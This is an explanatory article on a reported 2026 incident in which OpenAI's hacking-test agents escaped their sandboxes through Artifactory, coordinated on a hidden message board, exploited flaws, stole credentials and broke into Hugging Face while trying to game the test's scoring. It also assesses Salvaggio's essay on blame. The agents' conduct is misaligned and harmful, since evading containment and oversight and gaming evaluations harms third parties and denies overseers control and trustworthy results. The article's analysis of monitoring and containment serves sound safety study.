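# "Models Don't Go Rogue": the dispute over how to describe OpenAI's Hugging Face hack

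## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. No one at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out until about a week later. Much of the press used the word "rogue". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called it a "rogue AI incident" in the business magazine Fortune. At the end of August, the writer Eryk Salvaggio objected in an essay titled "Models Don't Go Rogue" that the word hides the human decisions behind the attack. How far the objection holds depends on details such as what the agents were working on and what OpenAI had built around them.

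An agent is a language model connected to software tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, the tools carry it out, the result comes back as text, and the model writes the next command. An agent can take thousands of actions towards a task without a person approving each one. Before and between actions, the model also writes working text, which researchers call its chain of thought. Much of what is known about this incident comes from reading that text. A company can start the same trained model as many times as it likes. Each run is called an instance and has its own task and working text. Nearly all the agents in this incident were instances of two models.

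Most of the public record comes from two reports published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The test

OpenAI tests models for hacking ability so that it can decide which safeguards they need before release. Safeguards are the things that limit what a deployed model does: classifiers that block dangerous requests, system prompts (standing instructions) that tell the model to stay within bounds, automatic reviews of risky actions, and monitors. During a hacking test OpenAI leaves the classifiers off, and there is a decent reason for that. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tried an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, with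 its default filters on. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used a single tool, and in the rest it made no progress towards an attack. A score like that measures the filter. (Whether the same reasoning excuses running without the monitors is another matter.)

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, the test that Wang and colleagues built. Each of its 898 tasks starts from a real flaw in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, so the agent has to go further and build an exploit, an attack that makes the software run code it should refuse. To prove that the exploit works, the agent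 must bring back a flag, a piece of secret data hidden where only such an attack should be able to reach it.

In the published version of the test, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and fails it if the first agent captured the flag by some route other than the flaw in the task. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had found a different way in for the other 90.

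Some of the tasks also have no solution, because not every flaw leads to a working attack. The designers don't have a known solution for every task, but they estimate that roughly 30 to 40% are impossible, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plain-language post that accompanied the technical report, gives a smaller figure of 198 tasks, or 22%, for which none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer. That figure may be lower because OpenAI's in-house version of ExploitGym left out the second check, so a flag captured by the wrong route presumably counted as a correct answer.

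OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. The sandboxes for ExploitGym had no direct connection to the internet. But programming constantly requires packages, ready-made code that other software depends on, so OpenAI let the agents get them through one service, Artifactory, which is made by JFrog and which OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies for the agents to install. This setup had two weak points. Artifactory itself could reach the internet, and agents in separate sandboxes all shared it, so each could see traces of what the others had fetched.

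### From a note in May to the attack in July

The first signs came during training, on tasks that were impossible to complete as given. OpenAI found that on May 8, an agent had a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no connection to Google Drive. It tried to reach the files through Artifactory and failed, leaving a file there in the process. On May 12, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, deliberately left a file as a note to any other agent that might be around: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

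Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, creating an unsanctioned message board inside a service meant for software packages. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the open internet for them, partly by using information from the board. One team at OpenAI saw some of this at the time, but the people who dealt with the trouble in July never learned of its significance.

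On June 11, OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model, according to a timeline that Willison, a software developer and blogger, drew from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. This appears to be the model that OpenAI now calls Internal Model 1, or IM1, and that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI trained it to keep going on long tasks and to work with other agents, among other things, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is about the same size and is a commercial product, though the agents built on it ran in July without the classifiers that customers get.

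Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity crashed Artifactory. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The agents had held that control since June 26. The responders took Artifactory offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and brought up a fresh copy on July 6. As a side effect, this wiped the message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and over the following days OpenAI launched ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents.

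Agents regained internet access in the first minutes of July 8, and that afternoon they had a new message board. A second one soon replaced it. Around 23:00 UTC, by Wijk and colleagues' estimate, an IM1 agent that was making no progress on its task noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents could read the folders' names. It began using the names as messages, and its first message asked for ideas about a bug that led nowhere. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

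Within hours the agents on the board had also worked out, from public information, how to compute the flag for any ExploitGym task without attacking anything. But some agents had found the ExploitGym paper online, and their working text and messages repeatedly mention the second check, which fails a flag captured by the wrong route. Much of the activity over the next days went into finding a way to fool that check.

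Hugging Face became a target because it hosts material related to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. On July 9 agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and then used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Its chain of thought opened with "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!", and it posted the credentials to the board.

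Early on July 11 the same agent extracted some of a Hugging Face server's secret credentials. That afternoon another agent ran commands on one of the servers. OpenAI estimates that from there the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level control of several Hugging Face server clusters. Agents joined in quickly. Of 533 that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part.

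At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped all at once, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. The remaining agents carried on at a slower pace until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

### What the agents were after

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It is an old problem and usually a mundane one, as when a model looks up the answer on a public website. The accounts of this case agree that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym but disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

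Hugging Face concluded in the summary of its technical timeline that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions. Schneier (2026) reprinted the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. But Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' working text, found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. By then the agents could already produce the flags, and many had decided their tasks were impossible.

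Minor details aside, the second version is better supported, because OpenAI conceded in its August post that most of the agents already had the correct flag, in many cases days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face. The datasets they opened there don't show which version is right, since material about ExploitGym would have been useful for either purpose.

The post also confirms that OpenAI's version of the test never ran the second check. The agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags they had computed on the first night, and nothing they did at Hugging Face added to their scores.

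### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was, or whether the model was a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an openly available one that had none. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

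The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any of its own data had been affected. On July 19 an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Agents were then working their way into OpenAI's own research systems, and that day they gained administrator control of a cluster there. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that evening (UTC). On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognized two that it had already replaced after the break-in.

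OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model, IM1, was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Both groups were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI was running. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of IM1, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

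Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions by the agents. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, collected credentials for its cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also tried to change the company's source code, but the change remained a draft.

According to the summary that Schneier reprinted, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to concern ExploitGym and CyberGym, along with some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. The agents stole little data given how much access they had, but Hugging Face staff still had to work around the clock to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

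OpenAI said in its July 28 update that, as part of the same attack, the agents also used credentials exposed online to get into four accounts on four other services. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### How far to trust the reports

OpenAI's report is a company's account of its own failure, which is a reason for caution, but its description of the break-in has outside support. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, and Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from its own records and logs it recovered from the agents' outside base.

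The METR and Redwood investigation is the nearest thing to an independent look at the agents' behavior. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

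OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered an agreed period from June 26 to July 13. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They had seven questions to answer, including one they added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its staff's response. The investigators could not run IM1 because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

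OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It limited verbatim quotations from the chain of thought to thirty and removed some context about how IM1 was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

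Another limitation is that the three authors could not read all this material in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice. In one case, its summary of an agent's submission to a Hugging Face code repository did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. The authors saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they say they might not have been able to tell.

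This matters more for some findings than for others. The counts look solid, because the investigators searched for the runs that had written 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their accounts of individual agents' reasoning rely more heavily on the summaries. They offer no independent check on how IM1 came to behave this way in training or what OpenAI's staff did with the warnings they had, so readers have only OpenAI's word on both.

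## What does the essay "Models Don't Go Rogue" argue?

Eryk Salvaggio is an artist and researcher who writes mostly about how people describe AI. His contributor biography at the online magazine Tech Policy Press lists him as a Gates Scholar at the University of Cambridge, where he researches AI and the humanities, and as an affiliated researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Rome. He also has a master's degree in applied cybernetics, according to his former group, metaLAB at Harvard. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and organizations. Like others trained in the field, Salvaggio often asks where a system begins and ends.

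*Models Don't Go Rogue* grew out of an interview with Salvaggio by Mél Hogan, a media studies scholar based in Canada. They spoke on August 27, the day after OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators published their reports. On August 31, Hogan released the interview as "Rogue", episode 89 of *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan*, and Salvaggio published the essay in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests. Hogan's description of the episode asks when AI is going rogue and when it is "just sloppy oversight" by the companies. She adds that people can disbelieve the companies' "doom-hype" and still be a bit worried about where things are heading, and Salvaggio's essay takes both positions.

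### The argument in steps

Salvaggio moves back and forth between what OpenAI did and what language models are. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards to find out how far the models could go. Salvaggio's phrase for this is "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'"
2. Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the tasks that the agents ended up discussing, 93% were ones that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also gave the agents no way to quit, he writes.
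3. There was a path to the internet through Artifactory, which he compares to a prison store.
4. The "1,200 agents" were copies of one mechanism. They had the same training and so tended to produce similar things, which means that a thousand agents could make one mistake a thousand times.
5. The agents' reasoning is just text. Training has shaped it by rewarding words that tend to lead to correct answers, and there is no separate thinking behind it. He calls a large group of such text generators a "stochastic flock", to avoid the suggestion of a shared mind in "swarm" or "hivemind".
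6. OpenAI should therefore have expected what happened. It had optimized a model to find exploits, and the model found some.
7. The responsibility is human. People at OpenAI built the model, took the safeguards off, gave it the test and let it run without monitoring it.

The sixth step depends heavily on what "expected" means. Salvaggio often writes as if the particular course of events was unsurprising, as when he says it is "no surprise" that training a model to coordinate would encourage it to leave notes for other agents. That is easier to say afterwards. A model that is good at finding exploits could also have failed the impossible tasks and stopped there, and his account of text generation doesn't rule this out.

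But he also has a weaker version of the claim, which is enough for his argument. In his glossary, *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says he does not think these systems are predictable. A laboratory can still know that it needs containment without knowing which accident will happen. OpenAI set up conditions in which unexpected things might happen, so on his view it was responsible for any gap in the containment.

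He gave similar advice before the attack. On March 20, in a talk to designers at the University of California, Berkeley, published as *Toward a Critical Agentic Systems Design Practice*, he listed seven warnings about agents, including "Do not expect agents to behave." He also told designers to plan for agents drifting further from their instructions than seems likely, and to include something that could allow or refuse the agents' actions. These warnings are too general to count as a prediction of the attack, but they show that he didn't invent his position to fit it.

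### Does the blame depend on what the models are?

The essay argues that the models are text generators with no will of their own, and that the people who built and ran them are responsible for what they do. Because Salvaggio argues for both claims at once, a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI would not be responsible if the models turned out to have something like goals.

That doesn't follow, as his own joke about the leash shows. Dogs have wants of their own, but if somebody lets a dangerous dog off its leash in a park and it bites a child, we blame the owner without first settling what the dog was thinking. If anything, a company that believes its models might act on their own has more reason to lock them in.

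Others also blame OpenAI, without relying on Salvaggio's view of language models. The software developer Martin Fowler, in *Fragments* (2026), compared the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory and faulted the companies for insufficient controls. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it." MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, call getting AI models to follow intended instructions an unsolved technical problem. Salvaggio would probably say that this places too much of the problem inside the model. But MacCarthy and Beier also blame the companies, for "improperly designed AI experiments" whose harms were foreseeable, and want the law to cover what companies do before they release a model.

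Two weeks later, Salvaggio came close to separating the two claims himself. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (2026), he wrote that a machine whose text opens applications or runs code has acted in the world "whether it has intent or not". He added that designers don't control every output, but they do set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the machine can act. This argument for holding designers responsible works whether or not the machine has intentions.

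The nature of the models could matter in one way. Suppose a landlord leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in. The landlord was careless, but most of the blame goes to the burglar, who chose to steal. If the agents were like the burglar, OpenAI could cast itself as the careless landlord. To rule out this excuse, Salvaggio only needs to show that an AI agent can't be blamed the way a person can. An agent could have plans and goals, as the dog does, without being blameworthy in that sense, so he doesn't have to win the much harder argument about whether there is any thought behind the text.

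Some people do treat who is liable as an open question. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) notice raises it for "runaway" agents that survive on computers around the internet. That would be a harder case, because there might be nobody able to stop them. In July the agents were part of OpenAI's own test runs, which its staff shut down once they noticed.

For Salvaggio, the claim about the models matters mostly because it affects what people pay attention to. If we think of the model as a mind, we ask why it did what it did, and he wants us to ask first which human decisions led to that behavior. This is a claim about the effects of language, and he had named the kind of language he meant before OpenAI admitted anything.

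### The "system from nowhere"

Salvaggio was using the phrase "system from nowhere" by July 16, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. He was then writing about a United Nations report. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he compared official definitions of AI over seven years. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act restored the language about design in 2024, but in 2026 the UN's panel described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who sets them.

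One of Salvaggio's examples is the UN report's statement that chatbots have "developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering their users. He responds that companies strengthened this habit by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then released the chatbots. Both versions can be true, but only his identifies people a regulator could hold responsible.

He set out the idea in full on August 16 in *The System From Nowhere*, an essay adapted from another podcast interview, with Zena Assaad. A system from nowhere is an AI system described without its makers, so that it seems to have emerged by itself. According to Salvaggio, the description depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. It can include only the software, or also the engineers, the managers, the workers who label training data and the data centers.

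The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the name as the title of a 1986 book, *The View From Nowhere*, which argued that people can step outside their own viewpoint and see the world more objectively, but only to a limited extent. The press critic Jay Rosen later used the phrase to criticize journalists who present themselves as standing outside the stories they cover. He argued that they still have biases, which they leave unexamined, and that they would do better to state their own perspective. Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, went further and called this kind of objectivity a "God-trick", the power to see everything while remaining unseen.

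Salvaggio takes mainly the name from Nagel, who wrote about how a person sees the world rather than how people describe a product. Rosen's criticism applies more directly, because a reporter who writes that "AI did" something can skip the awkward questions of how and why. Salvaggio also takes Haraway's point about power and applies it to AI companies, which collect everybody's data and use their models to describe the world back to us, while the people doing the describing stay out of view.

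For example, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet in the first minutes of July 8. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the story is that an AI escaped again. If we include the test environment, we also learn that the agents depended on a service that was itself online and that many of them had tasks no model had ever solved.

If the account includes the staff, it starts on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed two days later, and the agents got out again within about a day. If the account also includes the company's priorities, the obvious question is why the tests restarted so quickly. Salvaggio's general answer is that OpenAI prizes what it calls "research velocity", which he likens to the old social media motto "move fast and break things".

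In his own, blunter version in the August 16 essay, OpenAI optimized a model for coding and cybersecurity, ran it without guardrails and then "acted surprised" when it found exploits. He concludes that the incident looks more like incompetence than science fiction. He also wrote that OpenAI had tested the model on a machine with a live network connection. That was ten days before the technical reports came out, and the later essay gives a more accurate account of Artifactory's role.

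The exercise is useful, but it has limits that Salvaggio doesn't dwell on. A narrow boundary is still needed alongside the wide one. Knowing who restarted the tests doesn't explain why so many of the agents on the message board joined the attack, and OpenAI would need to know that to train a model that behaves differently. There is also no obvious place to stop widening the boundary. Salvaggio himself goes past any "scapegoat engineer" to an industry in which everyone must constantly escalate. By that point it is hard to say which person should have done what, and blaming an industry can obscure responsibility about as easily as blaming a machine.

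### What Salvaggio concedes

Salvaggio thinks there was a real security failure, and he sees "public relations spin trying to obscure bad security hygiene". He disagrees with people online who said the attack was a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called that theory "ridiculous", pointing out that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days and that law enforcement was involved.

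He also accepts that agents succeed at tasks ("that's the point"), and that nobody at OpenAI told them to hack Hugging Face. He calls the behavior less scary than talk of minds makes it sound, but "still worth worrying about". In the glossary he complains that people often misread him as saying there is no danger. The danger he means is a machine that writes fluent language and working code without thinking, used by people who treat it as though it thinks.

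Salvaggio makes his largest concession in the September article, where he borrows two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a thing predicts what it will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, while someone who takes the *design stance* predicts this from what its makers built it to do. Salvaggio says he often uses the intentional stance himself and that "what is the model trying to do" can be a useful question. He wants people to use both stances, and he criticizes those who hold strictly to the design stance because they treat language models as completely predictable or assume that anyone who talks about a model's aims has been fooled.

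Salvaggio therefore can't object to a sentence like "the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked", which describes what the agents were trying to do and helps predict what similar agents might try next. He objects to people who offer only this kind of explanation. He calls them "radical intentionalists" and says that, in the industry's rhetoric, they reject explanations based on design "outright".

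His evidence for that last charge is thin. His main example is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who spoke of the models as having a strategy for understanding how they would be graded. But Salvaggio reports in the same paragraph that Coxon also blamed competitive pressure for pushing companies to abandon safety protocols. And OpenAI's own August report covers how it trained the model, how the agents got out through Artifactory and which warnings its staff missed. A company that rejected explanations from design outright would be unlikely to have published that. However, the report came five weeks after OpenAI first announced that its models were responsible, and by then "rogue" was already in the headlines.

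## Which of OpenAI's decisions made the attack possible?

Salvaggio's case against OpenAI rests on three claims that he takes from the August reports: the company turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks and left a door open. Near the end of the essay he adds that it "didn't even monitor" the test. Each claim has some basis, but his wording of the first three is harsher than the evidence supports, and his wording of the fourth is arguably too kind to OpenAI.

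### Were all the safeguards off?

Salvaggio writes that OpenAI turned off "all of the model's safety mechanisms". In its technical report, OpenAI says "certain safeguards", which is accurate, though many were missing. The classifiers were off. The agents also ran without the system prompts that customers' agents get, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission and can block it or ask the user first. The monitors that read agents' chains of thought weren't running either.

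Other protections were still in place. The agents worked in sandboxes, behind controls on outgoing network traffic, and a security tool watched for suspicious activity. On July 9 an agent broke out into the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, and the network controls stopped it. (It then got around them through Artifactory.)

The models also kept whatever restraint their training had given them. AI companies sometimes test "helpful-only" models, which they train not to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't one of these, and Wijk and colleagues understood that IM1 wasn't either. Some agents found the message board, saw what the others were doing and declined to join in. One of them, quoted in OpenAI's August post, called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." So Salvaggio goes too far when he says testers turn off "anything that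 would make the model hold back".

Switching off the classifiers is normal for this kind of test. Wang and colleagues did it in their main experiments, with models from more than one company. The classifiers also caused trouble for the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, so OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove one safeguard, but that reason doesn't cover the several others missing from the test. A monitor that only reads what an agent writes can't lower the agent's score. A system prompt could permit unrestricted attacks on the assigned target and tell the agent to leave everything else alone. The August post more or less concedes the point by listing the missing protections among the causes of the incident.

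OpenAI has since tried to measure how much they would have helped. It built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, and compared two setups. The first used the short, generic kind of system prompt that OpenAI uses when it tests research models. The second used the system prompt and harness of a commercial product (a harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its commands to the tools). OpenAI found that the second setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the first.

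This number probably warrants caution, because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. "Can drop" may describe the best case. The company changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop. It names the product as Codex in one place and ChatGPT in another. It doesn't say which model it tested, and that may not have been IM1, which it shut down in late July.

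If the hundredfold reduction had carried over to July, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of about 700. The number could have been even lower, because agents drew each other in and a nearly empty message board would have attracted fewer. But it isn't clear that seven would have been safe, since a single agent both found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to extract the first secrets from a server.

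Even with these doubts, the result helps Salvaggio's case. OpenAI presents it as reassurance about its products, which have these protections. But it also suggests that OpenAI could have prevented much of the behavior by using protections it already had, which would have left the hacking scores largely meaningful.

### What was impossible about the tasks?

A task is impossible if its flaw can't lead to a working attack. Wijk and colleagues describe the impossible task given to the agent that started the main message board. The flaw was in decompression code whose output the program discarded unused, so triggering the flaw gave an attacker nothing to use in an attack.

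This was an unplanned result of how Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym. They used records of real flaws, which often show only that a certain input makes a program misbehave. Some of the Linux tasks come from a collection of flaws that people had already exploited, so those tasks are known to be solvable. Most of the tasks on ordinary programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs software on generated inputs to find ones that make it fail, and nobody had to show that those flaws could be used in an attack. Proving that an attack is impossible can take an expert a long time.

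OpenAI did give its models impossible tasks, because the test it ran happened to contain some. It was in a good position to know about them, since two of its researchers co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, although the academic co-authors designed the test and the companies mostly gave feedback and access to models. During its investigation, OpenAI counted the unsolved tasks using attempts from before the incident. It doesn't say whether anyone had checked for unsolved tasks earlier.

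Salvaggio writes that 198 of the 898 tasks "have never been solved by any model", but OpenAI claims only that "none of our models" had ever solved them. The ExploitGym paper doesn't support the broader claim. In its main runs, which lasted up to two hours per task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks. The scores of all seven models add up to 369, so even if no two models solved the same task, at least 529 went unsolved. The 198 is OpenAI's own later count, and nothing published rules out that another company's model could solve some of them.

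Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very hard, not "effectively impossible" as Salvaggio calls them. OpenAI's models have at some point produced a correct answer for the other 700 tasks, far more than any model managed in the paper, though some of that gain probably comes from longer runs and the missing second check.

Whatever the right label, these tasks had a lot to do with the trouble. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. This is partly because agents with easier tasks finished and left, so the board filled up with agents that were stuck.

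Being stuck wasn't enough by itself to lead an agent to the main board. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly across the tasks, several thousand of them had one of the 198, yet only about 1,200 used the main board. How long OpenAI let an agent work also mattered. It gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can get, and found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board. Many ran for days. Salvaggio leaves this decision off his list, though it was as much a human decision as any he includes.

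He does say that the agents had "no way to quit", which is wrong if taken literally. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, and nothing forced the agent to wait until it had a good one. Some agents on the board gave up their own chances to run experiments for the others.

OpenAI has a better phrase for the problem, "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". ExploitGym gives credit only for a working attack. An agent that correctly reports that its task can't be done gets the same score as an agent that does nothing. The agents could quit, then, but they had nothing to gain by it, and OpenAI says that they rarely did. (How training made them so persistent is a separate question.)

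### Was the door open?

There were two doors, one between the agents and one to the internet, and Salvaggio's metaphor fits the first much better.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but it gave them shared credentials for Artifactory, which let them leave files for other agents to read. Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from noticing each other. OpenAI says that the agents built the first message board, in May, "without exploiting a vulnerability". After the outage in July, OpenAI took the shared credentials away from new runs, but this didn't stop the July message board, because agents could still create folders in Artifactory without logging in.

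Internet access was different, at least for the hacking tests. In May, agents had to use a form of attack called server-side request forgery to make Artifactory fetch outside addresses. The takeover on June 26 used a previously unknown flaw. An agent sent Artifactory a forged administrator's pass with an invalid signature, together with a genuine token for renewing passes. Artifactory should have rejected the forgery, but it sent back a renewed administrator's pass with a valid signature.

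OpenAI blocked that route in early July, but within days the agents found other unknown flaws, called zero-days because the software's maker has had no time to fix them. Salvaggio himself writes, under his heading about the open door, that the model "finds an exploit in Artifactory". His comparison with a prison store is also better than the heading, since guards open the store's hatch for only one purpose.

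Artifactory's maker, JFrog, had shipped the flaws, so OpenAI looks less careless than it would if it had left the agents unconfined. But OpenAI was relying on a piece of software to contain agents it was running precisely to find out how well they could exploit software flaws. A test like that needs a second barrier that still holds when the first one fails. OpenAI now says that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust, although it still states in a heading of its technical report that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment".

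OpenAI deliberately gave some of its other agents internet access for certain training tasks through WebCache, a service that fetched web pages under central controls. On May 13, an agent with this access used a Hugging Face user's credential, which it had found exposed online, to look for a missing file. On May 26, agents found six more credentials, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there that could relay requests to other sites. These incidents happened about two months before the July attack, but OpenAI has no evidence that they led to it.

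### Who was watching?

Salvaggio's complaint that OpenAI "didn't even monitor" the test is right about the most useful kind of monitoring, which is scanning agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI had tools for this and was already using them on many of its main training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it says that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It also says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The tools it had at the time might not have done as well, since OpenAI has expanded and improved them using what it learned from the attack. But these agents wrote down their plans very openly, so detecting them wouldn't have required a sophisticated monitor.

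After one team's sightings in late May, the next warning came on June 27 and was more specific. A security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many points of a network to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, they worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

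Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, but OpenAI says its responders found evidence of this only after the outage in July. Even then, the leaders of the response didn't understand the importance of the message board, which other responders had identified eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain why that knowledge didn't reach the leaders.

OpenAI admitted in only one of its two August publications that not responding sooner was a mistake. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The plain-language post, published the same day, says they "should have".

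Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and got out through different flaws. A fuller investigation at the end of June might have missed those flaws too. But anyone who had connected the May sightings with the June alert would have had a strong reason not to give tens of thousands of agents access to the same service on July 7.

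This record supports Salvaggio's conclusion better than his own sentence does. OpenAI's staff looked, understood a good part of what they saw and let the test go on. That was a human decision. If they hadn't been looking, the failure would have been an omission, and the company could have pleaded ignorance. Salvaggio doesn't mention the decision, though it's in the technical report his essay discusses. It also complicates the picture of a company that took no interest. The on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision with the facts they had, and the larger fault seems to lie in how OpenAI passed warnings from one team to another.

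### Why did the tests restart so soon?

OpenAI resumed the hacking tests two days after it found the takeover because, it says, it had fixed the problem. The fixes had some effect. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but agents got through about 35 hours later.

OpenAI doesn't give competition as a reason for the hurry in either of its August publications. Salvaggio's remarks about speed and Jacob Coxon's about competitive pressure suggest that it was one, but neither of them was describing the decisions of June 27 or July 7, and Coxon had worked for a different company. OpenAI also doesn't say whether anyone on its staff argued for keeping the tests off.

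OpenAI does say that its security work since the attack has come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it describes the old network rules as a balance between security and usefulness. Delays would matter more to a company in a race, so competition is a plausible explanation. For now, though, it's an inference about motives, whereas the alert and the advice to carry on are documented.

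### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Within days, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August reports provide much of the detail he asked for.

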